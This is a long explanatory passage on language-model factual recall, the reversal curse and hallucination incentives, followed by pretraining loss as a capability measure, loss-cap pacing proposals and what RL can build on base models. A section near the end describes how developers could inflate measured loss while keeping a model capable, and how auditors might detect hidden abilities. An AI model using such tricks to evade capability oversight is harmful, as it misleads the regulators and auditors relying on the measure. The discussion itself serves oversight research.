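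The facts come from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. An automated pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out details that the preceding text didn't reveal, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard any questions with more than one right answer. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the 2,150 facts that remained.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it.

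Smaller models more often had not stored the fact at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, as expected if capacity limits storage. Recall improved less than encoding, and a larger share of the bigger models' errors involved facts they had encoded.

Frequency affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. This fits the idea that models store rare facts faintly. If models stored each fact either completely or not at all, it would be unclear why the rare facts they had stored were so much harder to recall.

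### How far the encoding figures can be trusted

Recall is scored more strictly than encoding. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as recalling it only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that failed each question on a random 8% of facts, independently of the others, would fail at least one question on 28% of facts. Part of the gap between encoding and recall therefore comes from the scoring. But the gap is still substantial without the reverse questions. GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts on direct questions alone.

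The passage may also help a model guess. It typically supplies about 100 words before the answer, and if those words describe a Manchester band in the early 1990s, only a few clubs are plausible. Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts, so the clues alone can't help a weak model much. A stronger model could infer more from them, which would make some of its guesses look like stored facts.

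The test can also miss stored facts. A model that answers correctly in three of eight attempts falls below the threshold, although it may hold a good deal of information about the answer. A model may also have learned the fact from a different document, whose wording would have been a better cue than the Wikipedia passage.

Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts and which developers tend to favour as training text. Even the facts on its least visited pages may appear well above the threshold frequency for a large model. The 95% to 98% figure therefore can't be extended to facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a technical manual.

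### Learning a fact in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), their test data described invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random to avoid overlap with facts from pretraining. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first.

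*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. For a sentence that gives the name first, the loss is

−log P(name) − log P(description | name).

Training on a sentence that gives a name before its description strengthens the link from the name to the description. It doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description, because the model predicts the name before it has seen the description.

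In principle, the forward link contains enough information to answer the reverse question. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | description) = P(description | name) · P(name) / P(description).

To find the name this way, a model would have to try every name it has stored and check which one makes the description most likely. It can't do that in the computation available for one token. As with the Rule 30 automaton, the computation is easy in one direction and hard in the other.

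Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the difficulty persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare under Zipf's law and a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. They propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. With the same total computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models.

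The reversal curse is moderate in the 2026 data. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. These facts are a milder test than the invented celebrities, because many of them probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training text.

The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and that only recall fails.

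But a one-way link from the band to the club would produce the same result. A model given four bands can use that link to pick the one that leads to the Boardwalk. The multiple-choice results show that the fact is in the weights, but not that the weights contain a separate link from the club to the band.

### One wording or many

The wording of the training text can also determine whether a model can use a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in an earlier part of their work with invented biographies, in 2023. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models learned to reproduce the text but could answer very few questions about people not covered in fine-tuning. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of these questions correctly.

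A model trained on only one version of a biography can predict the employer from all the text before it, including the birth date, the city and the university. A question about the employer may supply only the name. If the order of the sentences varies, the name is the only cue that always comes before the employer, so gradient descent strengthens the link between the two. Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence for this when they tried to read a person's details from the model's vectors at the name. They could do so after varied training but mostly not after training on a single version.

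Adding varied versions of some people's biographies also made facts about other people easier to extract, even though the others still had only one version each. The models had apparently learned a general way of attaching facts to names. This may be one reason a large model can answer questions about a fact it has seen in few wordings.

Calderon and colleagues wrote each question once in words close to the Wikipedia text and once in more natural language, and found that the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the training text, while Calderon and colleagues varied only the question. The models Calderon and colleagues tested had also trained on far more varied text, in which a Wikipedia fact is likely to appear in several forms.

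### Two lookups before one answer

To answer "In what year did the author of *Middlemarch* die?", a model has to recall that George Eliot wrote the novel and then that she died in 1880. Training text may state each fact many times without putting them together.

If the model answers without reasoning, it has to do both lookups in a single pass through its layers. The first lookup produces a representation of George Eliot partway through, and only the remaining layers can use it. If the link from George Eliot to 1880 is in earlier layers, the second lookup fails, although the model would answer correctly if asked about George Eliot by name. If the model writes "George Eliot" before answering, the name becomes part of the text, and the second lookup can start from the first layer.

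Ordinary recall failures are also more likely on two-step questions, because the model must recall two facts. GPT-5 correctly answers 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts, so two independent lookups at that rate would both succeed 69% of the time. If one lookup ran in the reverse direction, the figure would be 61%. These estimates assume the model combines the facts perfectly, so any difficulty in combining them would lower the figures.

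A correct answer doesn't always prove that the model made both lookups. For a famous novel, the training text may connect the title directly with the year of the author's death. A clean test needs pairs of facts that never appear together in the training text, which is hard to guarantee for real people and places.

### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning also helped with the questions from Calderon and colleagues, even though each needs only one fact. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

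The researchers favour the explanation that reasoning helps a model find a fact it has already stored. They rejected the idea that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is more likely to be right, because answers became more consistent when the models reasoned. Reasoning might also let a model derive the fact from other facts, but a question about a single fact rarely requires that. The researchers also cite concurrent work that attributes the benefit to extra computation and to related facts that the model writes down while reasoning.

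The difference between encoded and unencoded facts supports this view, though less strongly than it might seem. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive it. Derivation and recall are also hard to separate for reverse questions. For example, a model can list Manchester bands from the right period and check each one against stored facts about its first gig, using only the forward links.

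Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest, but the model had also missed more of the rare facts without reasoning. With reasoning, it recalled about 55% of the rare facts it had missed and 73% of the popular ones. GPT-5 recalled nearly the same share of the facts it had missed on reverse questions (73%) as on direct ones (70%), which narrowed the gap between the two question types from nine points to two.

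### Right answers that never come out

Models sometimes store a fact but fail to produce it even in a thousand attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models give with the information about those answers in their internal vectors. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one by hand if it hadn't appeared.

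They defined knowledge of a fact as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs,

where each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer. They ranked the answers in several ways. The external methods used only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, either for producing an answer or for judging it true. The internal method used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's vectors after it has processed a question together with a possible answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones that the model answered correctly.

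One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" just over 1%. It never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability put three pairs in the correct order, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

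On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% of all questions after excluding cases where the model produced a correct answer in other words or where the expected answer had a probability of 1% or more.

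These failures limit how much repeated sampling can help. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the samples by hand wherever it was missing raised it to 32%.

The probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe is given the answer and only has to recognise it. As with multiple-choice questions, a link that is too weak to produce an answer may be strong enough to confirm one. Some of the perfect rankings could also be luck, especially if a model produced only a few different wrong answers. With four wrong answers, a random ranking puts a given right answer first one time in five. Luck is less likely to explain the average gap, which was statistically significant for every model and every type of question.

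Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better cue may be enough to recall such facts. In the bus example, a passage about Swedish public transport would probably weaken the association with BMW. It is an open question whether a suitable cue exists for most of the hidden facts, because *Inside-Out* used one wording per question and the models answered without long reasoning.

### When a model has nothing to recall

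A model has to produce some continuation even if it hasn't stored the fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a lower bound on how often a good text predictor states falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe the cause as a failure of classification. If nothing distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, a base model will generate both.

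The argument uses facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, would therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that weren't in its training text. Names don't determine birthdays, so nearly all the new statements it generated would be false.

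This is a minimum for an ideal learner that remembers every fact after reading it once. Real models often need hundreds of exposures to learn a fact well, so they have to guess many more facts.

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" only when p is above one half.

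Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, adopted this kind of scoring for AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. At launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It measures how often a model guesses when it could have declined.

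Late-2026 models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its smaller counterpart Sol on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table shows four other models, with figures from the benchmark page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the share of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 and the guess rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published scores.

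| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest guess rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. Knowing more doesn't by itself make a model guess less. In April 2026, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a guess rate of 86%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a guess rate of only 8% on the current questions. How often a model guesses therefore probably depends more on post-training than on how many facts it has stored.

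## What the pretraining loss says about ability

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience test finished models, so their scores mix what pretraining stored with how post-training changed it. The pretraining loss is available before post-training begins. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the loss as a measure of progress that AI developers could share.

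Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, the compressor's quality should limit what everything built on it can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also lists his practical reasons. The loss is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

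### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model's loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on the same set of its own code, which it had held out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, so the unit is nats per token. The table converts some of the published values.

| Base model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity |
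|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 | 2.08 |

All of these are far below the 1.97 nats that the corrected scaling law gives for Chinchilla. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of text, since programming language syntax often leaves little choice about the next token.

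Pachocki says that an unnamed model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that he doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was therefore observed afterwards, in one series of models whose post-training was also improving.

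Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. If it is 0.6 nats, GPT-3.5 was 0.39 nats above it, and GPT-6.2 Astra has closed 59% of that gap. If it is 0.3 nats, the gap was larger and GPT-6.2 Astra has closed only 33% of it. The same series of losses could therefore mean that the models are running out of patterns to learn or that they still have most of them left to learn.

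### A faster fall since February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. It worked from the losses of 13 models and left the unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports a range of roughly four to ten times, which is wide because few models came out after February 2026.

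The scaling law predicts that if model size and training data grow by a constant factor each year, the loss will fall by less each year, because the two shrinking terms in the formula each lose a constant share of their value. A fall that speeds up needs another cause, such as a sudden increase in computation, better training methods or training data that more closely resembles the test code.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had spare computing power for larger training runs, and the five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for one. gw doesn't claim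 to have proved this but considers it the default explanation.

Anthropic's figures give some support to gw. In December, the company's chief science officer answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an unreleased internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times the earlier rate. This speed-up is much smaller than the one METR found for OpenAI, even though it includes an internal model and METR's figure does not.

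So part of the sevenfold figure probably reflects how little OpenAI's loss had changed before, and the rest is hard to attribute without knowing what went into each run. Raschka wants to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and data.

### How closely loss and ability move together

Even before OpenAI's figures, there was evidence that models that compress text better are more capable. In 2024, researchers compared public models from many developers and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression of new text improved. Training records of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters, also suggest that a model's loss is a better guide than its size to what it has learned. At a given perplexity, models of different sizes were improving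 most on much the same tokens.

The strongest recent test is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which post-training has taught to write out long reasoning. They have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

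The base model's loss and the finished model's release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. The date contributes substantially to that result, but the loss is also informative about models that different companies trained on different data.

Loss also seems a better guide to ability than the amount of computation used in training. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in existence. Better methods had lowered the loss without a matching increase in computation, so a measure based on computation would not reflect the improvement.

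### Rare tokens that decide the result

The average loss gives every token equal weight, but some tokens matter more to a task than others. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the point in a proof or program where the writer commits to a method, and training raises the model's probability for the right choice from 1/100 to 1/2. The loss on that token falls by 3.9 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004 nats, 1/200 of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A slight improvement in predicting indentation could lower the average by the same amount.

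Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star problem shows how misleading average loss can be. With five arms, a model that has learned only the easy lookup has a surprisal of ln 5 = 1.61 nats on the first node and almost none on the rest. Its average loss on a ten-node path is only 0.16 nats per token, although it usually chooses the wrong arm.

Much of the loss also comes from choices that don't affect correctness. A programmer can call a variable "total" or "sum", and a model that divides its probability between the two has a positive loss although either name would work. At 0.76 nats per token, the probability of reproducing a given 1,000-token program exactly is e^(−760), or practically zero, but the probability of writing some program that works may be close to one. Coverage, the total probability that a base model gives to all good answers, may therefore be more useful than its average loss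 for predicting what post-training can achieve.

### Smooth progress and sudden success

Even when the loss on the important tokens falls smoothly, success on a whole task can appear to arrive suddenly. If a task needs k steps, all of them correct, and the model gets each right with probability p independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

p^k = e^(−kL), where L = −ln p

is the loss on one step, assuming that each step has a single right answer. The table shows what happens as L falls.

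| Probability per step | Loss per step (nats) | Success, 10 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

Raising the probability of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the loss per step, but success on 100-step tasks hardly changes. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.995 lowers the loss by only 0.015 nats per step, but success on the same tasks rises from 13% to 61%. The model has a 50% chance of completing a k-step task when its loss per step is 0.693/k nats, so a task with ten times as many steps requires a tenth of the loss per step for the same chance of success.

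Long tasks with different numbers of steps would thus become solvable one after another while the loss declined steadily. This may partly explain why a model could seem to start producing new mathematics at a particular loss. It doesn't explain every jump, however. When Gu and colleagues mixed biographies into web text, the loss on the biographies themselves changed abruptly, so the models had really begun to store something new.

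Real tasks depart from the formula in both directions. A model that checks its work can repair a wrong step, which makes long tasks easier than p^k implies. Errors can also cluster at one hard step that is far less reliable than the others. A model that has a 0.999 probability of getting each of 99 steps right and a 0.1 probability on one more averages 0.024 nats per step, about the same as a model with a probability of 0.976 on every step. The two models complete this task about equally often, but the first needs to improve at only one step.

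After the base model is complete, reinforcement learning can raise p on the steps that matter. The published loss doesn't reflect this change because it describes the base model.

### Equal loss and different scores

OpenAI's models show how large this effect is. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

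| Model | Loss on the developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002 nats. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141 nats. Ability therefore does not rise by a fixed amount for each nat of loss reduction. METR's analysis supports this. According to 机器之心, the ECI did not start rising correspondingly faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

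Kaplan concludes that the pretraining loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A good base model with modest post-training will be at least fairly capable, and better post-training can make it much more capable. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, because o3 had learned to reason at length and GPT-4.5 had not. GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than GPT-4o, and it scored ten points higher. Neither of those two models had learned to reason at length, and their post-training was broadly similar.

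These pairs therefore show mainly what post-training adds. The evidence on whether two base models with the same loss can differ in ability comes from smaller experiments. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks had nearly the same loss but very different mechanisms. In the chess experiments by Finzi and colleagues, the model with the worse pretraining loss was better at evaluating positions. The loss doesn't measure epiplexity, the structure a model has extracted from its data.

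### How much ability grows at a fixed loss

Ivanov's 19 models allow an estimate of how far ability can rise while the loss stays where it is. He fitted a linear formula of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date,

after adjusting the losses for differences between tokenizers. The constant c is the yearly gain for models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Dividing the two gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Two open models with equally good base models but released 18 months apart would on average differ by about ten points.

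The date in the formula stands for everything that changed over time apart from the loss. Ivanov attributes most of this to post-training, which is plausible given the Sonnet and o3 comparisons. But it also includes any improvement in base models that doesn't show up in the average loss, such as better prediction of the few decisive tokens. Because newer models usually have both better base models and better post-training, 19 models is a small sample for separating the two effects. When Ivanov restricted the analysis to models from one developer, the estimate changed considerably, though 52% was still within the margin of error.

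Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, and doubts even more that it would hold if developers agreed to cap the loss. They would then shift their pretraining effort to post-training, so he thinks such a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If they are right, we could infer very little about the limits of ability from a constant loss.

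### Comparing losses across models

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the figures but has two main objections. The first is that the loss covers only pretraining and so leaves out at least half of what matters. He reads OpenAI's series as evidence that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. The second is that losses depend on details unrelated to ability, which differ between models.

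The tokenizer is the simplest of these details. Suppose a model needs 250 nats to encode a file. The loss is 1.0 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, and 1.25 if it splits it into 200 longer ones. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with about twice as many entries between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. If it doesn't, longer tokens would make the newer models look worse than they are and hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2024. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, as many compression studies do, removes the problem.

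Training data is harder to correct for. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Ivanov discusses the critique that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. An earlier experiment suggests how large such an effect could be. Banaei and colleagues left some arXiv papers out of training, and related documents still lowered the loss on those papers by 0.042 nats per token, about half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

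Changes in training data make losses on a fixed test difficult to compare, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They took one public training method and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Better data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds for large models, most progress in pretraining comes from the same changes in data that make losses difficult to compare.

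Ivanov replies to the critique about code that his estimate was almost the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data. The three kinds of text ranked the models similarly, although individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. Code is therefore unlikely to be far too narrow a test. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI's curve is exaggerated, because Ivanov studied other companies' models and OpenAI tested on its own codebase. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI itself calls the amount of held-out data small.

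### Losses that are high on purpose

A developer can also raise the loss without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues, like Ivanov, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z zero probability, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gives a probability of e^(−100) to a symbol that makes up one token in a thousand, its average loss rises by about 0.1 nats. That is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the model has lost only one symbol. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists less artificial ways to get a similar result. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which comes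 after the official loss measurement. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

A low loss on new text is much harder to fake than a high one, since a model can reach it only by predicting that text well. A high loss is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the weights may contain patterns that don't show in its predictions. To check whether an ability is absent or hidden, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and methods, then train the model a little further to see whether the ability comes back.

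## What reinforcement learning can build on a base model

Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. The argument applies above all to reinforcement learning, which taught models such as o1 to reason at length. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can make a good answer more likely only if the model sometimes writes one, or at least writes something that earns part of the reward.

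### How a reward changes the model

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can check answers by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model receives a question and writes a group of N answers, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

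Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.

Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Some versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the rewards. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and one answer in a group of 16 is right, its advantage before any such division is 15/16, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/16. Gradient descent raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The updated model then writes the next group of answers.

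If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When a single answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 16, only about 1.6% of groups contain a right answer, so about 159 out of 10,000 would teach the model something. With p at one in a million, 10,000 groups would most likely contain no right answer at all. But early successes raise p, and once it reaches 0.01, 15% of groups contain a right answer.

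### Pass@k and coverage

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one question, researchers usually draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. For p = 0.001, pass@k is 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024.

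Pass@k depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ].

Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from π, the distribution behind the training data, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of answers that are at least N times more probable under π than under the model, so a low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that if the training data contain good answers often enough, Cov_N governs the error that remains after sampling about N answers and keeping the best.

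The average loss is less informative because it averages the logarithm of the same ratio over all answers. Suppose every question has exactly one good answer. Model A gives each of these answers a probability e³ ≈ 20 times too low, which adds 3 nats to its loss per answer. Model B predicts 90% of the answers perfectly but gives the other 10% probabilities e²⁰ ≈ 500 million times too low, so its average excess loss is only 2 nats. On the first try, model B gets 90% of the questions right and model A gets 5%. With 100 tries per question, model A solves 99.4% and model B still solves 90%. Reinforcement learning could work on all the questions with model A, but on a tenth of them model B would almost never produce a success to reinforce.

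Chen and colleagues observed a milder form of this in small models trained on a graph problem. The excess loss fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the loss did. They therefore suggest choosing the checkpoint for reinforcement learning by a tournament. Each checkpoint is compared with every other by counting the held-out answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest.

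### How next-token training improves coverage

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. If K is the excess loss summed over a whole answer, then

Cov_N ≤ K / ln(N/e).

This guarantee is useless for long answers. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula would then require about 10⁴⁴ samples to bring Cov_N down to 0.1. In the graph experiments, K grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage at the end of training hardly depended on length.

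Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the logarithm. An answer that the model makes at least N times too improbable adds at least ln N nats to its loss. If 5% of the training answers were 1,000 times too improbable, they alone would add 0.35 nats per answer, and the model has little scope to make up for this on the other answers. A model with the lowest possible training loss therefore can't have many such gaps. Leaving out constants and small terms, their theorem states that

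Cov_N ≤ D_fine / (n · ln N) + D_coarse / n,

where n is the number of training examples. D_fine measures how many different models the learner has to choose between when small differences in probability count, and D_coarse does the same when only very large differences count. The length of the answers doesn't appear explicitly in either term.

A model can have good coverage even when its loss is very high. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and happens to be missing from the 5,000 training examples. The model that fits those examples best gives this answer a probability of zero, so its expected loss on new data is infinite, even though the answer it fails to cover appears in only 1 in 10,000 new examples on average.

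The theorem applies to the best-fitting model. It assumes that this kind of model can represent the true distribution and that the questions are the same before and after post-training. Chen and colleagues also prove that a single pass of plain gradient descent through the data can leave worse coverage on long sequences, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length. Coverage is necessary for choosing the best of N samples, but they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

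### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for a limit on reinforcement learning comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, with up to 1,024 samples per question. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version with 128 samples per question.

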